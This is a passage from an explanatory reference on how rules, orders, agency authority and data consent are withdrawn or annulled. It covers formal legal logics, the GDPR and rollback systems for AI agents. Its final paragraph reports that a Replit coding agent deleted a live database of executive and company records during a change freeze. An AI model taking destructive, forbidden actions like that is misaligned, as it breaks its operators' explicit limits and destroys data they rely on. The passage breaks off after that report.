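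Governatori and colleagues warned in 2007 that annulment could pose "a serious computational problem" when rules form long chains, and Tamargo and colleagues still called the general procedure potentially "very complex" in 2021. In the 2008 construction, annulling a rule adds three entries for that rule, two for each rule further down the chain and one for each independent ground for a conclusion. If 100 rules depended on the annulled one, the annulment would add 203 entries, or a few more if some conclusions had independent grounds.

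A computer can handle that number. It can compute the conclusions of an ordinary defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size, and *Computing Temporal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2013) proposed an efficient algorithm for the temporal version. Writing down the chain is harder. An annulment can reach a dependent effect only if someone has encoded every rule that connects that effect to the annulled rule, and those rules may be spread across many statutes.

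This machinery is necessary only because the system lets conclusions persist across repositories. Without that persistence, the program would recalculate everything from the current rules, and emptying r1 would be enough to remove b and d. But an abrogation with effect from time 10 would then remove them too. A system that represents both annulment and abrogation therefore needs a way to keep old conclusions and a way to stop them from persisting.

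### Facts do not change

Both formulas leave the set of facts, F, unchanged. After the annulment, it is still true that the woman had a low income in year 10, lived in the town and was a student. The program withdraws only legal conclusions, such as her status as needy.

Suppose the town also pays a heating grant of 300 euros to people with a right to a council house, and that she received it in year 10. Her right to the grant depends on d, so the annulment removes it. The payment is a fact and remains. In repository 2 the program can prove that she received 300 euros but not that she was entitled to them, and nothing follows about whether she must pay them back. For that, the encoder has to add another rule, such as:

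```
r5:  Paid^10, ann(Grant)^10  ⇒  Repay^(11,pers)
```

Section 49a of the German Administrative Procedure Act and Article 69 of the Vienna Convention are rules of this kind. The exceptions need their own rules. For example, under a rule that protects final assessments and outranks the rule on repayment, Anna would not get a refund of the German levy on shop signs.

Sometimes no new rule can make up for what happened. If the Italian court annuls Act 124, the program derives that the time limit kept running from 2008 to 2011. But the act prevented prosecutors from bringing the prime minister to trial in those years, and the annulment does not restore that time. A legislature could add a rule that extends the limit, but it might then be changing the criminal law retroactively against the accused.

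Whether something counts as a fact or a conclusion also depends on how the case is encoded. If the encoder enters "she is the tenant of 12 Mill Lane" as a fact, no annulment can affect it. If the same statement is derived from a rule that gives tenancies to people with a right to a council house, removing that right removes the statement too. Living at an address is plainly a fact, but a tenancy is partly a legal relationship, and the logic does not determine whether to encode it as a fact or a conclusion.

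## How do other formal models handle suspension, expiry and retroactive change?

Temporal defeasible logic has defined operations for annulment and abrogation but none for suspension, apart from the 2005 suggestion that a transient meta-rule could work as a "temporary annulment". *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems* (Pasetto, 2022) lists six operators that move a rule's start or end date. Each rule has only one start and one end, so these operators can shorten or lengthen it but cannot create a gap in the middle, as a suspension does.

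Symboleo, a formal language for contracts, includes suspension. According to *Subcontracting, Assignment, and Substitution*, a party can hold a power to "create, change, suspend, or cancel legal positions", such as the other party's duty to deliver. That power acts on a particular duty or power under a contract, not on a general rule. Palmirani and Ceci, in *FrameNet Model of the Suspension of Norms*, study how legislators word provisions that suspend or disapply a rule, which is a separate task from calculating the effects of a suspension.

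### Building a suspension from a void rule

The following construction is this reference's own. It relies on two features of temporal defeasible logic: a void rule stays in the system but yields nothing, and a rule can have different content at different dates. Take the city's monthly hygiene fee of 100 euros, which the council voted in March to suspend from April to June. The program adds two meta-rules to the March repository:

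```
(s1: ⇒ (fee: ⊥)^(April,pers)) @ (March,pers)
(s2: ⇒ (fee: Open ⇒ Owe100)^(July,pers)) @ (March,pers)
```

The first makes the fee void from April, and the second restores its content from July. They conflict from July onward, so s2 must rank higher from that month.

| | March | April to June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the fee rule | Open ⇒ Owe100 | Void | Open ⇒ Owe100 |
| New debt per month | 100 euros | None | 100 euros |

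This matches the legal result, in which the March debt survives and the fee returns without another vote. If the council had repealed the fee in March and re-enacted it in July, s2 would have entered the system only in July.

The construction does not settle what happens to duties that last longer than a month. Suppose a restaurant that fails an inspection must display a warning until it passes, and the council suspends that rule too. A restaurant that failed in February already has a persistent duty, and voiding the rule only stops new conclusions, so the warning stays up. An encoder who wants the duty to pause must block it from April to June and explicitly restore it in July, because a conclusion carries over only if nothing interrupts it.

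The wording of a rule's conditions also matters. The German director whose company became insolvent in May 2020 had to file in October if the company still could not pay. The restored rule produces that duty if its condition is *being* unable to pay, because that is still true in October. If the condition is *becoming* unable to pay, it was met while the rule was void, and the duty may never arise.

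Backdating a suspension raises another problem. Suppose the council votes on 20 May to suspend the fee from 1 April. If conclusions persist across repositories, the April and May debts carry over, because the rule is void but not empty. Making it empty for those three months would cancel both debts, which is closer to a temporary annulment. A moratorium leaves the fee rule as it is and uses another rule to postpone the payment date.

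### When a temporary rule ends early or late

Cristani and colleagues show that a program can treat the expiry of a temporary rule as an abrogation, by making the rule permanent and at the same time scheduling its removal for the expiry date. Translating a whole theory this way takes time proportional to the number of literals.

However, they point out that expiry and abrogation can have different purposes. If a legislature passes a rule for a natural disaster, it may want the rule's effects to end when the emergency does. An ordinary abrogation would let them persist.

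Legislatures often change an expiry date before it arrives. Cristani and colleagues define four operators for this. These differ in whether the new date is earlier or later, and in what happens during the interval between the two dates:

| New end date | Remove the rule for the interval but keep its effects | Remove both the rule and its effects for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Backward abrogation | Backward annulment |
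| Later | Forward abrogation | Forward annulment |

The program copies the rule, limits the copy to the interval, and then abrogates or annuls the copy. In the clearest example, a decree lets companies pay less tax for three months if they declare a need in the first month. After two months, the government extends the reduction by three months. Companies that declared in time keep the reduction, but no others can apply. This is a forward abrogation because the option to apply has ended while the effects of earlier declarations continue.

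The other examples fit the labels less well. The Italian parliament can replace an emergency decree with its own law before the sixty days end. If that law takes effect on day 40, the decree ends then. Cristani and colleagues class this as a backward abrogation, although they write that the decree's effects usually end when the decree does.

Their example of a forward annulment is an Italian region's call for projects to fund with EU money. If too few people apply by 30 June, the region might extend the deadline to 31 July. It can admit new applicants or only let existing ones add documents, and applications already made remain valid. But annulling the rule and its effects for July would cancel the extension. The definitions are partly informal, and an earlier passage uses "forward annulment" to mean shortening a rule. The two choices, about the date and the effects, are more useful than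 the names.

A temporary rule may itself suspend something. Cristani and colleagues imagine a sixty-day decree that suspends interest on fines for people who apply online and receive no refusal within thirty days. The constitutional court annuls the decree before it expires, so everyone loses the benefit, including people whose thirty days had already passed.

### Cutting years out of a tax exemption

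Tamargo and colleagues describe an alternative that attaches intervals to facts and conclusions instead of marking them as persistent or transient. In their example, a citizen was unemployed from 1980 to 1985, and the law exempts people from a tax in 1984 to 1986 if they were unemployed from 1980 to 1983:

```
Fact:  Unemployed^[1980,1985]
Rule:  Unemployed^[1980,1983] → Exempt^[1984,1986]
```

The legislature then changes its mind three times. Their revision operator would handle the changes as follows:

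1. **A new government ends the exemption for 1985 and 1986.** The program finds every minimal proof that the citizen is exempt in those years. From each proof it takes the item that concludes "Exempt", here the rule, and cuts those years out of its conclusion. The rule now grants an exemption for 1984 only. The program also adds ¬Exempt^[1985,1986].
2. **Trade unions win the exemption back for 1985.** The program shortens the ban to 1986 and adds Exempt^[1985].
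3. **The legislature ends it again for both years.** Exempt^[1985] falls entirely within the new ban, so the program deletes it.

In general, adding a statement α for an interval J to a set of facts and rules K gives:

```
K ⊗ α^J = (K \ S) ∪ out(S, J) ∪ {α^J}
```

S contains the items that conclude the opposite of α during J, and out(S, J) contains what remains of them after the program cuts J out. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) characterises this operator by five conditions. They require, among other things, that the program always accepts the new statement, that the result contains no contradiction at any one time, and that items that play no part in a conflict stay.

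In the second step, the program does not put 1985 back into the old rule, which is a weakness. The original exemption was only for people who had been unemployed, but Exempt^[1985] has no conditions, so it covers everyone unless the encoder writes the condition again.

Intervals make suspension easy to represent. If the hygiene fee runs from January to December, adding a ban on it from April to June splits it in two:

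```
Before:  Fee^[January,December]
After:   Fee^[January,March],  ¬Fee^[April,June],  Fee^[July,December]
```

Tamargo and colleagues explain that the point-based logic needs a persistent rule and a defeater to stop it in order to represent the same interval. They chose intervals because a revision then often requires changing only the dates.

The interval model is simple, but it has no repositories. After the first change, the revised rules contain neither the exemption for 1985 nor any record that it existed, so the program would need to store the old version separately. The program also recalculates every conclusion from the current rules, so effects that depended on the exemption disappear with it. This suits annulment but not an abrogation that should preserve acquired rights.

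### A retroactive change that cancels an earlier change

Every rule change discussed so far has been valid. But a legislature can retroactively change who had the power to change rules. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) models this with rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", a formula from the philosopher John Searle. For example, a majority vote in parliament counts as a change in the law.

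In one of their cases, both a monarch and a parliament can change rules retroactively:

- **Time 1:** Parliament enacts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white.
- **Time 2:** Someone builds a fence and so has a duty to paint it.
- **Time 3:** The monarch removes the fence rule with effect from time 1, and the duty disappears.
- **Time 4:** Parliament removes the monarch's power to end rules, with effect from time 0.

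The program then replays the whole history without that power. Parliament enacts the fence rule, and the builder acquires the duty. The monarch's decree at time 3 now has no effect, because the monarch had no power to issue it. The fence rule and the duty are back, although nobody has re-enacted the rule.

A retroactive change can also invalidate itself. Suppose parliament votes at time 1 to remove its own power to end rules, with effect from time 0. If the vote succeeds, parliament had no such power at time 1, so the vote cannot succeed. King and colleagues resolve this by letting a change take effect only if it is valid in the history it produces, so the vote fails and the other rules continue to apply. They show that at least one consistent history always exists.

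The same test can restrict retroactive laws. In a case based on British tax legislation, a change is valid only if it creates no new tax duty in the past. The government tries to replace a lenient tax rule with a stricter, backdated one, which the model treats as two separate changes. Removing the lenient rule creates no past duty, so it succeeds. Enacting the stricter rule does create one, so it fails, and the country is left with no rule on this tax. A legislature would surely want both steps to succeed or fail together.

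According to King and colleagues, the meta-rules in Governatori and Rotolo's logic cannot express this test, because a meta-rule's conditions refer to a single state and cannot compare the old history with the new one. *Governing Governance* (2017) also reports that temporal defeasible logic had not been extended to norms that govern other norms, as when several levels of government regulate one another.

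A model that replays history has no ready way to backdate a rule's removal while keeping some of the rule's effects. Removing the rule from the past also removes every duty it created, as in an annulment. A removal that applies only to the future leaves existing duties in place, because in the model, a state of affairs continues until something ends it. Suspension is simpler, since an authority can deactivate a rule in April and reactivate it in July.

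### An AI planner that checks before it acts

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, apply changing norms to an AI agent's plans. In their main example, Karli first tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. The agent keeps both statements and works out what she currently permits:

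- A later permission makes an exception to an earlier ban that is equally broad or broader.
- A later ban cancels an earlier permission that is equally broad or narrower.
- A narrower ban makes an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first.
- If a ban and a permission overlap only in part, the ban prevails in the overlap, whichever came first.

If Karli has said nothing relevant, the designer chooses whether the agent treats an action as forbidden or allowed. Forbidding is the safer default for private information.

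These rules make some bans hard to withdraw. Suppose Karli forbids the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, then changes her mind and says, "You may share my medical records." The agent still keeps the prescriptions from him, because the narrower ban prevails even though it is older. To lift it, she has to give a permission at least as specific as the ban.

The agent checks Karli's current wishes just before it carries out a plan, and stops if it cannot show that she permits the action. This check applies only to future actions. If the agent shares information with her husband on Monday and she forbids it on Tuesday, the agent will not tell him again on Wednesday, but he still knows. The model has no rule about information the agent has already shared. Karli could not fix this by ordering the agent to ask him to delete the list, because Olson and colleagues treat obligations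 as permissions. Her order would allow the agent to ask but would not make it do so.

They tested the method with SocialBot, an agent that learns what users like and whom it may tell. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is that SocialBot can't say, because the ban and the permission overlap only in part.

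SocialBot answered all 1,536 synthetic dialogues correctly. This is good evidence that the program implements its rules faithfully, since the dialogues covered every type of conflict the researchers had defined. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because the test involved only one kind of action, sharing preferences, and the agent cannot yet weigh the wishes of several people against one another.

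### Comparing the models

Intervals are the simplest choice for a suspension with fixed dates. If a retroactive removal must preserve some past effects, the logic with repositories is the best starting point, because it can carry old conclusions into a new version of the law. King and colleagues' model is the most useful when someone disputes whether an earlier change was valid.

| Model | Retroactive change | Dependent effects | Suspension | Rules about rule change | Implementation |
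|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governatori and Rotolo | Yes, with two dates per query | Annulment removes them; abrogation can keep them | No operator, but possible with a void rule | Meta-rules | Algorithm for the temporal logic |
| Cristani and colleagues | Yes | As in Governatori and Rotolo | No operator | Meta-rules | Translation into a logic without temporary rules |
| Tamargo and colleagues, with intervals | Yes, but without a record of earlier versions | Recalculated from the current rules | Cut the middle out of an interval | No | Mathematical definition |
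| King and colleagues | Yes, by replaying history | Recalculated in each replay | Deactivate the rule, then reactivate it | Yes, including whether a change is valid | Left for future work |
| Olson and colleagues | No | No | State a ban, then a new permission | No | SocialBot |

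## What happens when a person takes back an order, an authority or a consent?

A program can distinguish an abrogation from an annulment only if someone has recorded which one the legislature meant. People who withdraw an instruction often don't say which they mean. A manager who regrets the daily lunches may write only "please stop the lunches". No official journal shows when her instruction began or ended, a court is unlikely to rule on the three days already charged, and she may not have thought about those days. There are default answers for such cases in philosophy of language, agency law and data protection law.

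### Annulling, retracting and amending

An order is a speech act, something a person does by speaking. It puts the hearer under a duty and entitles the speaker to complain if he ignores it. Laura Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, distinguishes three ways of undoing speech acts:

- **Annulment** establishes that an act never took effect. A man posing as a police officer orders a driver to hand over her licence. She thinks she must obey, but he had no authority, so she never had a duty.
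- **Retraction** ends the effects of a sound act. In November 2000 Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, then took the concession back as the numbers in Florida tightened.
- **Amendment** changes what a speaker said or how strongly it binds. "Lock up tonight. Well, if you have time" turns an order into a request.

Annulment in this sense fits the declaratory theory of unconstitutional statutes, because it shows there was nothing to remove. Retraction works like an abrogation ex nunc. It ends a past act's effects but cannot make it true that they never existed. Caponetto has no separate category for suspension, such as putting the lunches on hold until the auditors leave.

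A retraction is void unless it meets six conditions:

1. The speaker has already performed the act.
2. The act was sound. If the false officer says "never mind" as the driver reaches for her bag, he retracts nothing, because she had no duty.
3. The same speaker performed it. An organisation counts as one speaker, so in 2018 a new head of Amnesty International could withdraw an award that the organisation had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009.
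4. The relevant audience, usually the original one, recognises the retraction. Nobody can take back a promise by muttering to himself on the sofa.
5. The act's effects are still in force.
6. It is possible to end those effects. A greeting seems to fail this test.

The speaker should also want to undo the act and behave consistently afterwards. If a manager cancels an order and then punishes the assistant for not carrying it out, she breaks the consistency condition, but the order is still cancelled.

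Someone who retracts an order admits having given it, but not that it was a mistake. So an assistant who was told to order lunch and later hears only "I take it back" has no reason to conclude that the earlier lunches were unauthorised. Someone who says "I never told you to order lunch" denies having given the order, and without a record the assistant may be unable to disprove it.

### Taking back an order after someone has obeyed it

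Under the fifth condition, nobody can retract an order that the hearer has already carried out, because the duty ended when he fulfilled it. Caponetto describes a boss who orders an employee to copy a large number of documents by hand, then retracts the order when the employee has almost finished. The retraction works because some pages remain, but it does not give her back the hours she has worked, and she may reasonably feel aggrieved.

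Withdrawing a standing instruction ends only the duties still to come. If a manager tells an assistant to order lunch every day and withdraws the instruction on Thursday morning, the assistant no longer has to order lunch from then on, but has already fulfilled the duties for Monday to Wednesday.

Once an order has been obeyed, there is no duty left to retract. But an order to spend money also gives permission to spend it, and an assistant who spent money on a manager's order on Monday still needs that permission if an accountant later questions the charge. The manager cannot remove it by retracting the order, because retraction does not change what was permitted on Monday. She would have to show that the order was void. An order can be annulled even after it has been obeyed, so a driver who has already handed over her licence can still discover that she never had to.

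If the manager says "I take that back" after the team has eaten the lunch, she may mean that her original order was void, or she may be giving a new order, such as to ask for a refund. Neither is a retraction, and the assistant should find out which she means.

### Revoking an agent's authority

The café heard neither the manager's instruction nor its withdrawal. Agency law covers situations like this, in which an agent deals with third parties on a principal's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes two kinds of authority:

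- **Actual authority** exists when the agent, at the time she acts, reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that he wants her to do so.
- **Apparent authority** exists when a third party reasonably believes that she has authority and the principal's own words or conduct gave rise to that belief.

Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke actual authority even if he agreed not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.11, apparent authority continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

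Suppose a furniture maker has Priya buy timber for him from a local yard. On 3 March he posts a letter revoking her authority, which she reads on 5 March. On 8 March he phones the yard to tell it. She places four orders:

| Order | Actual authority? | Apparent authority? | Must he pay the yard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, oak for 4,000 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 March, pine for 2,000 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
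| 6 March, ash for 3,000 euros | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 March, beech for 1,000 euros | No | No | No |

The furniture maker owes the yard 9,000 euros. He can hold Priya responsible for any loss on the ash, because section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within her actual authority. He cannot hold her responsible for a loss on the pine, because she could not have known about a letter still in the post.

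An older treatise, in its section *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, advises principals to notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else likely to be misled by the former agency. If the principal authorised only a single act, the agent's power ends without notice once she has performed it. This is close to Caponetto's fifth condition.

Authority can also end without being revoked. If Priya learns that the workshop has burned down, she should probably conclude that its owner no longer wants oak. Some powers continue even if the person who gave them tries to revoke them. A borrower who gives a lender the power to sell his car if the loan is not repaid normally cannot revoke that power, because it exists to protect the lender.

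When a principal's words are unclear, the agent should follow any meaning she knows he gives them, and otherwise read them as a reasonable person in her position would. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes this rule from section 2.02. The rule is about granting authority, but it suits withdrawing it too. If the furniture maker has just complained that his shed is full, "stop buying timber" probably means a pause.

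After the revocation, Priya must account to her principal for the money she has handled and return his property, such as a company card. She still may not use his confidential information for her own purposes, but she may now compete with him, because the ban on competition lasts only as long as the agency.

Priya does not have to cancel the oak order, and normally she may not, because cancelling a contract on her principal's behalf requires authority she no longer has. If she phoned the yard on 6 March to cancel, the yard might rely on her apparent authority, and he could lose timber he wanted. If he wants the order cancelled, he must cancel it himself or give her a new instruction.

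These rules apply to people and organisations. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot legally be an agent even when it acts as an intermediary, so the rules extend to AI only by analogy.

### Withdrawing consent to the use of personal data

Lena lets her gym use her photo in its advertising, and in June she changes her mind. Article 7(3) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) allows her to withdraw her consent at any time, and the gym must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The advertisements it published in May remain lawful. But under Article 17 the gym must erase the photo unless it has another legal ground for using it or an exception applies, such as needing the photo to defend a legal claim.

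Storing personal data is a form of processing and needs a legal ground for as long as it continues. Lena's consent justified keeping the photo in May but no longer does in June, so erasing it is not a retroactive effect of the withdrawal. The gym must also tell anyone to whom it disclosed the photo about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

*When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of an employee who appears in printed brochures and then withdraws consent. The withdrawal stops future use but cannot recall copies already in circulation. The employer must act at once on everything it controls, document what it cannot change and explain those limits to the employee.

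The GDPR also has a form of suspension. If Lena disputes the accuracy of her data, Article 18 lets her require the gym to restrict its use of the data while it checks. The gym may still store the data but generally may not use it without her consent, and it must tell her before it lifts the restriction.

Suppose instead that the gym had copied Lena's photo from her social media page without her consent or any other legal ground. Article 17 would again require the gym to erase it. But the May advertisements would also have been unlawful, so the authorities could fine the gym and Lena could claim compensation for any harm.

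### AI models trained without a legal basis

The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's national privacy authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers what happens when a developer trains an AI model on personal data without a legal basis. An authority can fine the developer or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing only part of the dataset is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, or even the model. Any such order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining the model would be enough.

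Whether the unlawful training also affects later use depends mainly on whether the model still contains personal data:

- **The developer uses a model that contains the data.** The authority decides case by case. If the developer relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing its interests against those of the people affected, the unlawful training counts in the balance.
- **Another company uses such a model.** The authority considers whether that company properly checked how the developer had obtained the data. The company cannot ignore a court's finding that the training was unlawful.
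- **The developer made the model anonymous first.** The GDPR does not apply to operating the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The authority can still act against the developer for the training itself.

The duty to check resembles the good-faith test for someone who buys a car from a fraudster. The rule on anonymous models is harder to accept, because a developer may keep the commercial benefit of unlawful training. The EDPB reasons that the GDPR protects personal data and an anonymous model contains none. To rely on this rule, a developer must show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The EDPB also cites a stricter Italian rule, under which nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection law.

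If Lena had consented to the training and then withdrew her consent, the training would remain lawful under Article 7(3). The developer would still need another legal ground to keep using a model that contained her data. If the model was anonymous, it could stay in use whether she had withdrawn her consent or never given it. The two cases would then differ only in whether the developer was liable for the training.

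Later guidance suggests that withdrawal of consent will seldom matter for data collected from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October, notes that private developers often rely on legitimate interest. *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, concludes that the draft effectively rules out consent because scrapers have no direct relationship with the people concerned. Those people can instead object under Article 21, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims.

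The EDPB also adopted guidelines on anonymisation, which could make the exemption for anonymous models harder to obtain. According to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (Iceland's Data Protection Authority, 2026), data may still be personal if someone can isolate one record, link it to other sources or work out facts about a particular person. In a factsheet on scientific research, the EDPB (2026) also confirms that researchers may refuse to erase data if erasure would make their research impossible or seriously impair it, though they must interpret this exception narrowly.

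### Where the common pattern breaks down

Orders, authority and consent share a default: a withdrawal applies only to the future.

| | Order | Agent's authority | Consent to data use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the withdrawal reach? | The person who received the order | The agent, and third parties to end apparent authority | The organisation using the data |
| What happens to earlier acts? | The person was right to obey | They bind the principal | They remain lawful |
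| What must the other side do? | Stop | Stop, account for money and return property | Stop and normally erase the data |

The default is fair because the person who changes her mind can choose when to tell others, who can act only on what they know. It also explains why the furniture maker pays for the pine and, less comfortably, for the ash, since he was better able than the yard to prevent the misunderstanding.

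The duties to return property and erase data limit this default without contradicting it, because keeping something requires permission for as long as it is kept, while a finished act required permission only when it was done. Priya was entitled to carry the company card in February, and the gym was entitled to store the photo in May, but Priya may not keep the card, nor the gym the photo, once the permission is withdrawn.

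Even if an instruction was void from the start, what was done under it may still stand. Suppose the manager never had authority to order the lunches, but the company had opened an account at the café and named the assistant as its contact. The café could reasonably believe that the assistant was allowed to order, so the company would have to pay for all three days and take the matter up with the manager.

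## What can an AI agent actually undo?

When a treaty turns out to be void, the Vienna Convention requires the parties to restore the earlier position only as far as possible. How far an AI agent can do the same after carrying out an instruction depends mainly on the kind of action it took.

Suppose a bookshop owner tells an AI agent on Monday morning to run a 20% sale. The agent lowers the prices in a file that the shop's website will load at midnight, pays 200 euros for an advertisement and emails 400 customers. That evening the owner withdraws the instruction.

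- **The agent can reverse the price change exactly.** The shop uses version control, software that keeps every earlier version of a file, so the agent restores the morning's prices.
- **It can only compensate for the advertisement.** It cancels the booking and gets 150 euros back. The shop's accounts still show both payments, and 50 euros are gone.
- **It cannot undo the emails.** It can send a correction, but customers have already read the first message.

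Deleting data without a copy can't be undone, just like sending an email. Closing a browser tab is harder to classify, because reopening it may not restore unsent text. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored it from an editor with formatting.

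Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact reversal. The agent must have a complete record of the earlier state, it must have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. The price file meets all three conditions on Monday evening. After midnight it fails the third, because the agent can restore the file but cannot change the fact that some customers bought books at the sale price.

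People disagree about whether sending a message can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate apps through their screens, holds that a cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Both rules give too little weight to the message's content. A second message repairs most of the harm from a wrong meeting time, and changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but nothing can make a reader forget a colleague's diagnosis.

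Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call. They found that 203 of the tools change something, and labelled 115 of those irreversible. These figures are rough. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with only 75 of 148 labels and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than originally labelled.

### Later work gets in the way

By Wednesday a colleague has added ten titles to the bookshop's price file. If the agent now restores Monday's version, it deletes those titles.

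Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on small text files. A program edited a file, a second writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and the program then tried to undo its own edit in three ways. Each result was the same in all four versions of the file:

| Later change | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
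| Another paragraph | Erases the later work | Stops | Removes only the program's edit |
| The same line | Erases the later work | Stops | Stops |

Simple undo commands failed in similar ways in other systems. In Git, a widely used version control system, the command removes the latest saved change from the current history. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the command removed hers and left the agent's in place. In a database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other person's row.

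A check that only compares the result with the starting state can pass even when someone has lost work. A better test also checks whether later legitimate changes have survived. Waghmare and Sufi did not test two writers acting at the same moment, which would be harder.

### How a saga undoes a long task

An ordinary database transaction either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. To guarantee this, the database may lock the data involved until the transaction ends, and a task that runs for hours then holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of short transactions, with compensating transactions ready in case the sequence cannot finish. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, describe how a saga with steps in a fixed order works:

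1. The designer divides the task into steps and writes a compensating action for every step except the last. The last needs none, because its success completes the saga.
2. Each step takes permanent effect as soon as it succeeds. Other people can see and use its result while the saga is still running.
3. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

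If the fourth step fails, the sequence is:

```
T1  T2  T3  (T4 fails)  C3  C2  C1
```

T4 has no compensating action in this sequence because a failed transaction leaves no effects to undo. The reverse order matters when one step builds on another. An agent that opened an account and then paid money into it must take the money out before it closes the account.

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham write that compensation undoes a step "from a semantic point of view" and need not restore the database's earlier state. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, illustrates the difference with a trip that consists of three flights and a hotel. With invented prices, suppose the agent has booked the flights when the hotel turns out to be full:

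| Step | Paid | Compensating action | Refund | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hamburg to Madrid | 180 euros | Cancel third | 150 euros | 30 euros |
| 2. Madrid to Lisbon | 90 euros | Cancel second | 70 euros | 20 euros |
| 3. Lisbon to Hamburg | 210 euros | Cancel first | 150 euros | 60 euros |
| 4. Hotel in Lisbon | Nothing | None | None | None |

The saga has worked as designed, but the traveller has lost 110 euros and has no trip. Microsoft therefore recommends offering her another hotel first and letting her decide whether to cancel. If a similar room costs 80 euros more, she will probably take it rather than cancel.

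Cancellations can fail too. The system should record its progress, and each cancellation should be safe to repeat, so that a retry does not claim the same refund again. Microsoft also advises developers to put irreversible steps after all the important checks. If the agent had emailed the itinerary to a client before it tried to book the hotel, no compensating action could have recalled the email.

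### Rollback systems for AI agents

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let language models act first and have people check the results. It combined an undo function with limits on the damage an action could do.

Many later systems borrow techniques from databases. *POLAR* (2026) reports that SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while it plans a task, and that STRATUS has a separate "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions. *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent make reversible local changes but holds back every external effect until it has checked the task as a whole.

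*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each class of action differently. It lets a hotel booking go ahead at once and cancels it if the task fails, but it holds an email in a queue and sends it only if the task succeeds.

The researchers first tested Atomix on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or other traces of failed steps. Atomix had 17 clean successes (57%). Restoring a saved checkpoint and trying again did about as well, with 16, while six other methods had success rates between 0 and 7%. Atomix failed to complete the other 13 tasks cleanly, although the researchers deliberately made faults frequent and used GPT-4.1, a model well behind today's best.

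The second test separated Atomix from checkpoints. In 500 trials, the agent prepared an email and the task then failed or became invalid, so the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint and retry | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |

Sagas did badly because they act only after the email has been sent. Checkpoints failed when the agent repeated a step and sent the message again. Atomix sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks, so its score did not come from blocking everything. Two other methods also made no mistakes, but they needed more code for each tool.

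The result for mislabelled tools is the most worrying, because someone has to classify every tool correctly in advance. If a task ends with two irreversible actions and the second fails after the first succeeds, Atomix can only report what happened.

Software can always return an agent's own context to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains. Restoring the context can also cause errors, because a technically sound checkpoint may contain a plan based on outdated assumptions, as *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) warns. If the bookshop owner withdraws the sale on Monday evening and the software then restores the agent's memory from Monday noon, the agent loses its record of the withdrawal and may carry on with the sale.

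Atomix is designed for tasks that fail before they finish. It treats a task's effects as final once the task succeeds, so it does not help a principal who changes her mind two days later. Microsoft's design covers her case, because it stores the compensating actions and can run them when a customer cancels a completed booking.

### A clean-up that deleted the wrong database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze on changes to live systems.

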